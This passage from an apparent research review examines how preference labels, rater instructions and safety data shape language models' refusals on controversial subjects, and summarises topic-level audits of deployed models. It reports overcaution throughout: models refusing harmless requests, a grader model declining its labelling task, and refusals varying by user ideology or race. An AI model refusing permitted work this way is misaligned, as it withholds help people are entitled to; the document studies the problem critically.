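If raters reward avoidance, refusals should win more often than they lose. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report refusal rates of about 72–73% among both winning and losing answers in the same Anthropic dataset, and conclude that refusal alone does little to distinguish them. Giving their best reward model a refusal label for each answer raised the score for its predictions only from 0.74 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guesswork. A measure of toxicity raised it to 0.80.

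But the refusal rates are suspiciously high. Nearly three quarters of the dataset is requests for ordinary help, often with cooking, and it's hard to believe that models refused most of them. Oprea and Bâra do not describe how they detected refusals.

The lengths they report suggest a possible explanation. They give the average winning response as 956 characters, but the final answers in this dataset average about 73 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 300 characters. The 956 figure is much closer to the length of a whole conversation. The winning and losing versions of a conversation are typically identical up to the final answer. If the refusal detector was also run on whole conversations, it would have counted the same earlier turns on both sides, and the two refusal rates would have been close whatever the raters preferred.

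Even with a perfect detector, pooling all subjects could hide an effect on one of them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer refuses. Raters prefer the refusal in 360 of the 800 pairs about everyday subjects (45%) and in 140 of the 200 pairs about abortion (70%). Overall, they prefer it in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, so the analyst sees no preference. A model that can tell the subjects apart could still learn to refuse questions about abortion.

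*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that comes closer to separating subjects. The researchers convert the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks each difference into a few recurring features, about four per pair out of a possible 32. A language model describes each feature in words, and another checks that the description fits new examples. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for the answers' length.

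They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features most relevant to silence, with the change in win rate, in percentage points, in the last column.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
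| PRISM | Gives substantive information in response to a prompt about abortion | +11 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

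In Anthropic's data, raters generally disliked evasive answers but preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. These opposite preferences could partly cancel out in a pooled comparison like Oprea and Bâra's.

The PRISM results are the most informative about controversial subjects, because participants deliberately discussed such subjects and scored answers according to their own taste. They preferred answers that gave real information about abortion. They marked down definite opinions, but marked down refusals to give an opinion even more. A balanced, neutral summary of the arguments about abortion would have most of the features these participants liked, as long as it didn't announce that the model has no personal views.

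So without instructions, people like PRISM's participants would probably not train a model to avoid the subject of abortion. An instruction to avoid taking a position might even go against their preferences, if it led them to reward disclaimers they would otherwise mark down. But the abortion feature appears in only 4% of PRISM's pairs, and contractors trying to satisfy a client might judge differently.

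Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations and that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to. But a model can learn from a correlation even if the feature isn't the reason raters chose as they did.

The preference against refusals was strongest in LMArena, where users compare chatbots and often voted for toxic answers over refusals. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, a reward model's safety score improved by 37% without reducing general performance. A developer could reasonably do the same, but would need to limit the correction to dangerous requests, because reversing every vote against a refusal would also reverse the votes of users who just wanted a direct answer about abortion.

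Researchers can barely use some datasets to measure whether raters prefer answers that avoid a question, because the answers differ little in whether they do. On subjects such as abortion and religion, the answers in Community Alignment differ mostly in which values and suggestions they contain, while those in PRISM differ in whether they engage with the question.

### Questions that never get a label

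A subject can also be missing from the data because the labelling procedure produces no label for it. Such gaps are unusually easy to find in Symbolic Preference Labeling because the system derives its labels from eight published rules. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built it so that outsiders could trace each label to the decisions behind it (*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*).

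A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first fills in a form. It assigns the prompt to one of ten topic categories and records whether the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional framing, whether the user asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions, and whether each answer refuses, gives substantive information or points to sources of help. The rules then use the form to give each answer one of five verdicts, which are, from best to worst, helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict is preferred.

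Eight of the ten categories count as sensitive, including self-harm, violence, privacy, sexual content, and chemistry and biology. If a prompt on one of these topics asks for instructions, refusing is justified and complying is harmful. If it doesn't ask for instructions but has one of the three framings, the rules favour a substantive answer over a refusal.

That leaves out plain questions. Lyu and Rahmani give "why are some chemical reactions dangerous?" as an example of a harmless question on a sensitive topic. It doesn't ask for instructions, and under their definitions a merely informational tone is not an educational framing. Working through the eight rules for such questions gives these verdicts:

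| Answer | Self-harm | Other sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive answer | None | None |
| Refusal that points to help | Justified refusal | None |
| Refusal that doesn't | None | None |
| Neither refuses nor informs | Partial compliance | Partial compliance |

A pair of answers gets a label only if both have verdicts and the verdicts differ in rank. On most sensitive topics, answers to a plain question can never get a label, even if one is good and the other is evasive. For plain questions about self-harm, the only pair that can get a label is a refusal with a helpline number and an empty answer, and the refusal wins. An accurate, informative answer can't win because the rules give it no verdict.

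The rules have no separate category for abortion and don't settle which existing one applies. If the model classifies a question about abortion as "out of scope", which is meant for subjects close to a sensitive one, no pair of answers can produce a label. If it classifies the question as "benign", a substantive answer is preferred to a refusal. The data's effect on how a trained model handles abortion would therefore depend on this classification.

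It is unclear how many questions are lost this way in practice. Only 5 of 481 pairs dropped out because no rule applied, but Lyu and Rahmani had selected the 481 from pairs already labeled in an earlier run, so the true share could be much higher. Of the 465 pairs they kept, 10 were about self-harm, 3 were about sexual content and none was out of scope.

Some questions also kept their labels because Llama classified prompts as educational too generously. Compared with the majority view of six human raters, it wrongly classified 36 prompts as educational and missed only one. If it had classified none that way, 61 of the 292 labels on prompts marked as educational would have disappeared. Out of 2,572 prompts, Llama classified 1,382 as educational, GLM-4.5-Air 771 and Mistral Large only 276. When Mistral filled in the prompt part of the form, 29 of the 465 pairs lost their labels because no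 rule applied, compared with 10 when GLM did.

The AI can also decline to fill in the form. In the check against human raters, Llama failed to return a usable form for 8 of 200 prompts, all among the 22 marked as both harmful and about self-harm. It instead refused and encouraged the person to seek help, as if the prompt had been addressed to it. It returned usable forms for 19 harmless prompts about self-harm and for all 356 prompts considered for training. But in a larger dataset, a grader that behaved like this would remove part of a subject before any rule or rater could consider it.

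Where the rules did apply, they mostly discouraged avoidance. The researchers generated some answers under an instruction to decline anything that touched a sensitive area, even educational requests. Those answers lost in 346 of the 465 pairs and won in 75.

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B on these pairs five times with different random seeds. Its refusal rate on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 45.2% to an average of 40.8%. Its refusal rate on toxic prompts fell from 86.1% to 85.0%.

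They also compared two ways of labelling the same 443 pairs. After training on labels from the rules, the model refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts. After training on labels from Llama, which acted as a judge without the form, it refused 45.6%, about the same as before training. The two sets of labels disagreed on 93 pairs, so changing about a fifth of the labels in a small dataset changed how often the model refused. These rates pool all subjects, so they cannot show whether the model became more or less willing to answer the plain questions that the rules had left unlabelled.

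## Training experiments that vary the instructions, the raters or the data

Lyu and Rahmani labelled the same pairs in two ways, and the resulting models refused at different rates. Such a comparison can show cause, which guidelines and audits cannot, because if researchers train two models identically except in one respect, any difference between the models comes from that respect or from chance. Other teams have varied the raters, the instructions, or the amount of safety data. None of them directly measured which subjects their models avoided, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

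### Different raters and different aggregation rules

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. They used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The model had no safety filters, and an average of three people rated each of the 1,761 pairs of prompt and answer.

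The researchers then trained seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimization throughout and the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
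|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White | Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences, of about 3 to 5 percentage points, are statistically significant, and the researchers found them consistent across the seven models. So differences between groups of raters can carry over into trained models, which studies of raters alone could not show. The effects did not extend to other qualities, however. Training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

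The aggregation rule mattered more. For this comparison, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings and changed only how they handled disagreement.

| Rule | Change in toxicity, compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | −0.039 |

Coarser ratings also weakened the effect. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two points, the change in toxicity shrank from −0.242 to −0.198.

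Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority voting discards. The amount of data probably also explains part of the result. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of pairs, so the unanimity rule would have left only about 260 pairs, whereas keeping everything gave the models 5,475 ratings. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per pair and worked nearly as well as keeping every rating.

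Keeping only unanimous pairs moved the models least here, although it moved the model furthest towards refusing in the invented abortion example. That example assumed unlimited data, but a real developer who discards disputed pairs may have too few left to teach the model much.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of these choices makes a model avoid subjects. Neither a refusal nor a good survey of views is toxic, so the least toxic model could be the most thoughtful or the most evasive. A deflection such as "It sounds as if this weighs on you" might even score well for emotional awareness. The researchers released their code and data, so someone else could repeat the training and count the refusals.

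### An instruction to be neutral

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found that training a model to be neutral can make its answers fuller, the opposite of what we would expect if "do not take sides" led to silence.

Four writers working with Google produced 300 answers on 89 controversial topics, including abortion, euthanasia, gun regulation and transgender rights. Some answers were neutral and others deliberately slanted. For the neutral ones, the writers followed Wikipedia's policy that editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. They had to attribute opinions to the people who hold them, state uncontested facts plainly, avoid judgmental language and indicate how much support each view has. Wikipedia states explicitly in the policy that neutrality doesn't mean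 leaving views out. The team departed from the policy by allowing widespread moral positions equal standing with scientific studies. It also limited answers to one or two paragraphs.

Three to five people scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an answer needed at least 3 to count as neutral. Under the scoring guide, answers that were "neutral but not informative" scored between 2 and 3. "This is a complex issue" would therefore fail, although it takes no side and could easily pass under Google's earlier safety rules for LaMDA.

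Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics on which scientists agree and topics that call some people's dignity or validity into question. They also excluded disputes that involve no ethical dilemma, such as which sports team is best. Writers dropped any answer that their colleagues still hadn't approved after two rounds of revision. The study therefore covers disputes that suit a balanced overview, and doesn't show how neutrality training affects answers to questions on which the evidence favours one side.

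The researchers trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, to imitate the 132 best answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on all 300. To test it, they asked it ten questions about each of the 89 topics and about 30 new ones, such as nuclear energy and voter ID laws. An AI grader judged whether each answer was neutral and whether it contained supporting details such as facts, statistics or examples.

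| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral, 89 topics | Neutral, 30 new topics | Details, 89 topics | Details, 30 new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 43% | 56% | 55% |
| Instructed to be neutral | 81% | 80% | 37% | 31% |
| Instructed, and trained by imitation | 97% | 98% | 58% | 66% |
| Instructed, and trained by imitation and reinforcement | 99% | 99% | 85% | 86% |

Across all 119 topics, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with supporting details from 60.25% with imitation alone to 85.21%. The fully trained model's results did not differ significantly between the original topics and the new ones.

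In the second row, adding only the instruction to each question made PaLM 2 neutral twice as often but much less informative. The share of oversimplified answers rose from about 34% to 58%. Training on examples that were both neutral and informative more than reversed the loss of informativeness. This test gave the instruction to the model, and a human rater might interpret it differently. Still, a developer who asks raters for neutrality would be wise to tell them to mark down uninformative answers as well.

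The improvement on new topics also depended on the training method. The successful version adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers trained the whole model by imitation and reinforcement, 84% of its answers on the original topics had supporting details, compared with 63% of its answers on the new ones. A developer using that method could get detailed answers about abortion but less detailed ones about subjects missing from the training data.

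Supporting detail is an imperfect measure of how much a user learns, because a model can invent details, as the researchers acknowledge. Neutrality can also keep a model from doing what the user asked. When a user who opposed online anonymity asked for arguments against it, the model trained by imitation gave some and then argued the other side. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines for ChatGPT asked raters to prefer an argument "without qualifiers" in such cases.

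Unlike that study, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusals. Training a model to treat political viewpoints consistently raised its even-handedness from 82% to 98%, while refusals fell from 4% to 0%. The model volunteered opposing views in 43% of answers, up from 39%. Evidently, neutrality training doesn't have to produce refusals, at least when a user asks for help arguing one side.

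### Principles from the public and from a developer

Unlike these two experiments, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of written rules. The researchers used a training method in which an AI grader chooses between answers according to a list of principles. They trained one model on the list Anthropic was using for Claude, which they called the Standard constitution, and another on a Public constitution written with the help of 1,002 American adults. The two models had the same earlier training, human ratings for helpfulness, prompts and random seeds.

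Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each proposal, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other, and they kept proposals that scored at least about 0.723. A rule supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and narrowly fail. This method favours rules with broad appeal. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the researchers kept neither proposal, but they did keep several that called for objectivity.

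The models scored about equally on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but they sometimes treated disputed questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the Public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. Both models declined to judge whether climate change is real, but the Public model also reported the overwhelming scientific consensus.

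The Public model seems to have been more reluctant to give political opinions. When Huang and colleagues gave both models questions from opinion surveys, the Public model's answers resembled those of Americans less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the Public model refusing more often, usually with a statement that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. They don't report how often either model refused.

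The same emphasis on objectivity can explain both results. Under one Public principle, the AI grader should choose the answer that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion". On the moon landing, an answer full of evidence fits this principle better than "I have no view". But when a survey question on whether abortion should be legal has a few fixed responses, choosing one means expressing an opinion, so declining fits better.

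In an ordinary conversation, the Public model could survey the abortion debate instead of refusing to answer, because its constitution also favours balanced information "that reflects all sides of a situation". The opinion questions may therefore overstate how often the model would refuse to answer its users.

A likely source of the Standard model's evasions is the instruction in its constitution that the grader should prefer answers that don't imply the model has "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". A grader could mistake the statement that astronauts reached the moon for an opinion, especially if the user's question makes it sound controversial. Other Standard principles favour answers that are cautious or unlikely to offend a sensitive audience. These might also explain why the Standard model wouldn't say whether dogfights to the death should be banned. The Public model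 said they should "absolutely be banned".

The public's rules could also lead a model to refuse requests. One rule favours the "least scary" response, and the model trained on these rules refused to tell a very scary story about death. The Standard model, which had no such rule, began one about a girl alone in her house at night. People who voted for the rule did not necessarily want the model to refuse to tell scary stories.

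These examples show the kinds of difference that written principles can make, but not how common the differences are, because two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts designed to bring out contrasts. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the rule about opinions or any other single rule, since the constitutions contain 75 and 58 principles and overlap by only about half.

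### More safety data, more refusals

Older experiments varied the amount of safety data. They deal mostly with dangerous requests, but they also show how a model can learn to refuse questions that nobody wanted it to refuse.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the model much safer on risky prompts, and its average helpfulness score hardly changed. But over-refusals, which Meta calls false refusals, became more common.

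When trained on all the safety data, Llama 2 wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, so a test using only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem almost completely.

Meta also experimented with telling the model to be safe and responsible, collecting its answers, and training it to give them without the instruction. This improved many poor answers to dangerous prompts, but could make good ones vaguer and full of generic concerns. It led to more false refusals when used on ordinary prompts. Meta therefore limited the technique to adversarial prompts, and kept a new answer only if its safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

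In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found a similar trade-off with far less data. They combined 20,000 general instructions with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples and trained three small models on each mixture. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer without noticeably reducing their general ability. Adding more made them refuse harmless questions such as "How can I kill weeds?"

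Bianchi and colleagues tested models on controversial subjects such as vaccination and immigration, but the 40 prompts were instructions that a safe model shouldn't simply follow. One was to explain why disabled people are inferior. Refusing that is reasonable, so a good score wouldn't show that a model could still discuss immigration.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested human safety ratings in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their raters had worked with similar prompts for months and had detailed instructions on when the model should refuse and when it should comply. The raters obtained four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the first model trained with it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation.

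The raters' instructions were to reward compliance, but the answers selected for them to rate gave too little evidence that refusing could be wrong. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal that received a low score. Overall, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. As a result, the reward model gave refusals of safe prompts nearly the same score as helpful answers. This resembles the invented case in which raters never compared a balanced survey with a refusal.

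Mu and colleagues corrected the data by adding a poorly rated refusal to every safe prompt. They compared the model trained on this data with one trained only on helpfulness and one trained with their own method. Human evaluators judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Refused safe prompts | Gave disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
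| With corrected human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| With rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Even after the correction, the model trained on human safety ratings refused about one safe prompt in seven. In one example, it wouldn't explain how to steal a base in baseball.

The rule-based method replaces a general judgment with many small ones. An AI grader estimates the probability that an answer refuses, contains an apology, criticizes the user, and so on. The developer adds these estimates to the usual reward:

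total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and the weights w depend on whether the model should refuse or comply with the prompt. If the model refuses a safe prompt during training, it loses reward immediately, even if nobody anticipated that refusal when collecting the data.

Models trained with smaller graders refused more safe prompts, so the quality of the grader matters. The rules covered erotic content, hate speech, crime and self-harm, where developers can specify fairly precisely when to refuse. A grader can tell whether an answer contains an apology more easily than it can judge whether an answer gives a fair account of the abortion debate.

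### How refusal spreads

A model can learn to refuse requests for baseball advice even though nobody at OpenAI told raters to discourage it. Training changes how a model responds to patterns, and the word "steal" appears both in requests to rob people and in questions about sport. If the training examples repeatedly pair such words with refusals and rarely show a harmless use being answered, refusing whenever the words appear fits the data well. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the habit, because the reward model has learned from the same lopsided examples.

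*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. Researchers trained small models on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one of the two. Examples of performing the other task made up 10% of the refusal training. Models that had first learned from a balanced curriculum began refusing the permitted task far more often than models that had learned from an imbalanced one. How far refusal spreads may therefore depend on training done long before raters see any answers, although copying symbols is very different from discussing politics.

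The form of the refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 of the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues and found that most of the refusals first declined the request and then gave a reason. The reason could help a model tell similar-looking requests apart, because an explanation of why burglary is harmful has little to do with baseball, while a sentence like "I can't help with that" fits any subject.

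*Think Before Refusal* (2025) offers some support for this idea. The experiment kept the same safety examples but varied the share that included written reflection on the request, in steps of 10 percentage points. As that share rose, Llama 2 refused harmless prompts less often, with no loss of safety. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones from the same families.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more direct way to reduce false refusals. Meta added helpful answers to borderline prompts to the training data, including harmless requests that contain alarming words, and tracked false refusals alongside safety violations. Meta also found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety.

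Refusals could spread to political subjects in the same way. People who argue about abortion often use words such as "kill" and "murder", and arguments about immigration contain ethnic labels like those that set off refusals in the audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. So a model might avoid a political subject because of safety ratings on crime or hate speech, even if its raters had no instructions about controversy. None of these experiments tested whether this happens with ordinary political questions.

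Training can also lead a model to give fuller answers on topics its training examples didn't cover, as Hoffmann and colleagues' model did on 30 topics. Whether ratings of answers about abortion make a model more or less willing to discuss euthanasia may depend on whether the answers raters preferred had substance or were only polite.

### The missing experiment

Apparently nobody has published an experiment that changes only the sentence about controversy in rater guidelines, trains models on the resulting judgments, and measures how often the models avoid each topic. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) studies a related question, how well models apply written principles that they didn't see in training. Its method reduced the share of refusals that were blunt from 58.5% to 34.2%, but the number of refusals fell only from 702 to 632. The results do not show which subjects the refusals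 concerned.

The experiment would need five versions of the same guidelines, one for each type of instruction found in real documents and one control.

| Version | The sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Control | "Check each answer for spelling mistakes." |
| Take no side | "Prefer answers that take no side on controversial subjects." |
| Describe several views | "On controversial subjects, prefer answers that describe the main views." |
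| Treat as sensitive | "Treat controversial subjects as sensitive." |
| Decline | "Prefer answers that decline to discuss controversial subjects." |

The control version would also contain an extra sentence, in case adding any instruction at all makes raters more careful. Researchers would assign raters to the versions at random, so that each group had a similar mix of politics, age and strictness.

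For each prompt, all the raters would judge the same answers, including a refusal, an empty hedge, a balanced survey and a stated opinion, and would compare every pair. OpenAI's first set of human safety data shows what can go wrong otherwise. With 40 subjects, 25 prompts on each and six pairs per prompt, each version would need 6,000 comparisons. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more for a human comparison, all five versions would cost at least $30,000. Giving the same guidelines to an AI grader, to check whether people and machines read the sentence differently, would cost less than $300.

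Even before any training, the raters' choices would show how they understood the instruction. If raters told not to take sides preferred refusals to surveys of the different views more often than the control group did, they would have read "do not take sides" as "do not discuss". If they preferred refusals no more often than the control group, but the model trained on their choices still became evasive, the training would be the cause.

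Next, the researchers would train the same starting model on each version's ratings, repeating the training with several random seeds. They would ask each trained model identically worded questions on disputed and ordinary subjects and count refusals, deflections and empty hedges. Some subjects should be absent from the training data, to measure how far avoidance spreads to new subjects. Others should be uncontroversial but have alarming vocabulary, such as pest control, to distinguish avoidance of controversy from avoidance of certain words.

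The effect of an instruction on topic-level silence would then be

(D₁ − O₁) − (D₀ − O₀)

where D and O are the rates of silence on disputed and ordinary subjects, with the subscript 1 for the instruction and 0 for the control. Suppose the model trained under "take no side" were silent on 30% of disputed questions and 10% of ordinary ones, and the control model on 14% and 9%. The instruction would have added 15 percentage points. Subtracting the rates on ordinary subjects prevents a general increase in caution from looking like avoidance of controversy.

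With three raters per comparison, the human ratings would cost at least $90,000, but researchers could reuse them to train a model under each aggregation rule. That would show whether an instruction does more damage when a developer takes a majority vote or discards disputed pairs. A university could run the whole experiment on a small open model. But small models may extend refusals to other subjects more readily than large ones, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment on a large model to measure the effect of its own guidelines.

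## Which subjects deployed models avoid: audits by topic, language and user

Outsiders rarely see what a company told its raters, but anyone can test the finished model and count the questions it doesn't answer. An audit like this can show which subjects a model avoids, how often, and with which users, but it can't identify the cause, because the model's behaviour reflects everything the developer did, including adding filters that raters never saw.

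### Reciting Wikipedia

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, by Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), covers the widest range of subjects. Their system, AI Watchman, repeats its test every two weeks. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, added 20 that Chinese censors heavily suppress, and grouped all 421 into 52 categories. They chose up to ten Wikipedia articles per topic, 3,121 in all, and asked each model to repeat the text. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so when a model refuses, the subject is the likely cause.

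Between July and September 2025, the researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot, giving DeepSeek the articles in both English and Chinese. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. They counted a response as a refusal if the model returned an error code or used a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat".

| System | All articles | Chinese sensitive topics | Category refused most often |
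|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| OpenAI's filter | 2.4% | 5.2% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |

Although the averages are low, DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the articles on subjects such as censorship in China, probably because of Chinese rules on content.

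GPT-4.1 most often refused articles about Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. It cited an article's length in about 70% of all its refusals, but length was not a reliable explanation. From mid-August the researchers shortened such articles and tried again, and GPT-4.1 still refused some of them. It also declined an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, although it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Still, articles about presidents tend to be long, so length rather than politics may explain some of the refusals that look political.

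The filter can also flag a passage about a political subject simply because it mentions deaths. It labeled 81.5% of its flags as violence, and one flagged passage was about the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and daughter.

AI Watchman also detected two sudden changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the filter showed no increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%. It refused "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", citing dosages and "potentially dangerous procedural details". About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%. The Texas legislature had just passed a bill letting private citizens sue distributors of abortion pills. The researchers wonder whether OpenAI changed its policy in response, but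 they acknowledge that this is speculation, and OpenAI announced no change.

These changes sound bigger as percentages than they were, because there were only about ten articles on each subject. GPT-5's 20% on abortion was two articles, and GPT-4.1's 60% on Israel was about six.

To check whether the refusals on abortion were flukes, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 several articles 100 more times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times, while it never refused "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular runs, so a single attempt per article can be misleading. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, which is plausible. But they ran the extra attempts after the rise, so the results can't show how often GPT-4.1 would have refused the same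 articles in August.

People seldom ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, and a model that won't recite an article may still discuss its subject. GPT-5 refused to repeat the article on ethnic stereotypes but supplied a neutral summary. A model that recites "Abortion" word for word might still deflect when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. AI Watchman's phrase list also misses answers that substitute different text without refusal wording. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan, it instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which AI Watchman doesn't count as a refusal.

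### Survey questions from different users

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models for opinions instead. The models answered questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, covering ten contentious topics, on a five-point scale. Each question came after a short biography of the user, and the 2,700 biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Five models refused at least 1% of these questions on the first attempt, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both from late 2026.

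| Model | Refusals, all topics | Most-refused topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza, 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion, 72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion, 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion, 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion, 17% |

Haiku refused 72% of the questions on abortion but only 4.5% of those on Gaza and 2.5% of those on Ukraine. The two Llama models refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. Because the task was the same for every topic, these differences are among the clearest signs in any audit that models avoid particular subjects. A blanket instruction to avoid controversy would presumably have covered gun control too, so either the developers had narrower rules or something else produced the pattern.

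Refusal rates also depended on how the user was described. Llama 3.1 refused 34.6% of questions from users described as conservative and 21.2% from those described as liberal. For Llama 4 Scout the figures were 13.5% and 3.1%, and for Haiku they were 25.5% and 16.2%. Haiku's rate was lowest, at 11.9%, for users described as politically neutral.

The effect of race was less consistent across the three models. Llama 3.1 refused 43% of questions from users described as Indigenous, compared with 25% to 31% for every other group. The difference appeared even on subjects the model usually discussed, such as gun control, where it refused Indigenous users 32% of the time and White users 10%. But Llama 4 Scout and Haiku both refused White users most, Scout by a small margin.

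*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. Users revealed their views gradually, which is closer to ordinary conversation than listing their race, age and ideology at the start. They then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Some users revealed nothing before asking. Other conversations, about pineapple on pizza, served as a control with nothing at stake.

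The table shows how often each system declined to give its own view. Timoneda counted a balanced survey of views as a refusal.

| System | Abortion, all users | Abortion, user's views unknown | Pizza, user's views unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 100% | 3% |
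| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The pizza column helps show whether a model avoids a particular subject or avoids giving opinions in general. Gemma never took a position on abortion, but it hardly ever took one on pizza either unless the user took one first. DeepSeek and Mistral behaved similarly. These three seem to avoid volunteering opinions on any subject, although Timoneda cautions that the judges often disagreed about their pizza answers. Claude and Grok gave opinions on pizza but not on abortion, so the subject clearly mattered for them.

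Even when it withheld an opinion, Gemma usually began with a long account of both sides, which would tell most users a good deal about the debate. The systems also did not avoid every political subject. Five of the six gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism, whatever the user believed. Claude took no position in 96% of its answers on Catalan independence, while DeepSeek usually took one, though it often withheld an opinion on abortion.

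When answering questions about abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own view to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to everyone else about 3% of the time. Haiku, from the same developer, was more likely to refuse conservatives. The tasks and models differed, which may be enough to explain the contradiction, but these results are still a good reason not to infer a company's policy towards conservatives from one audit of one model.

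### When the request names a group

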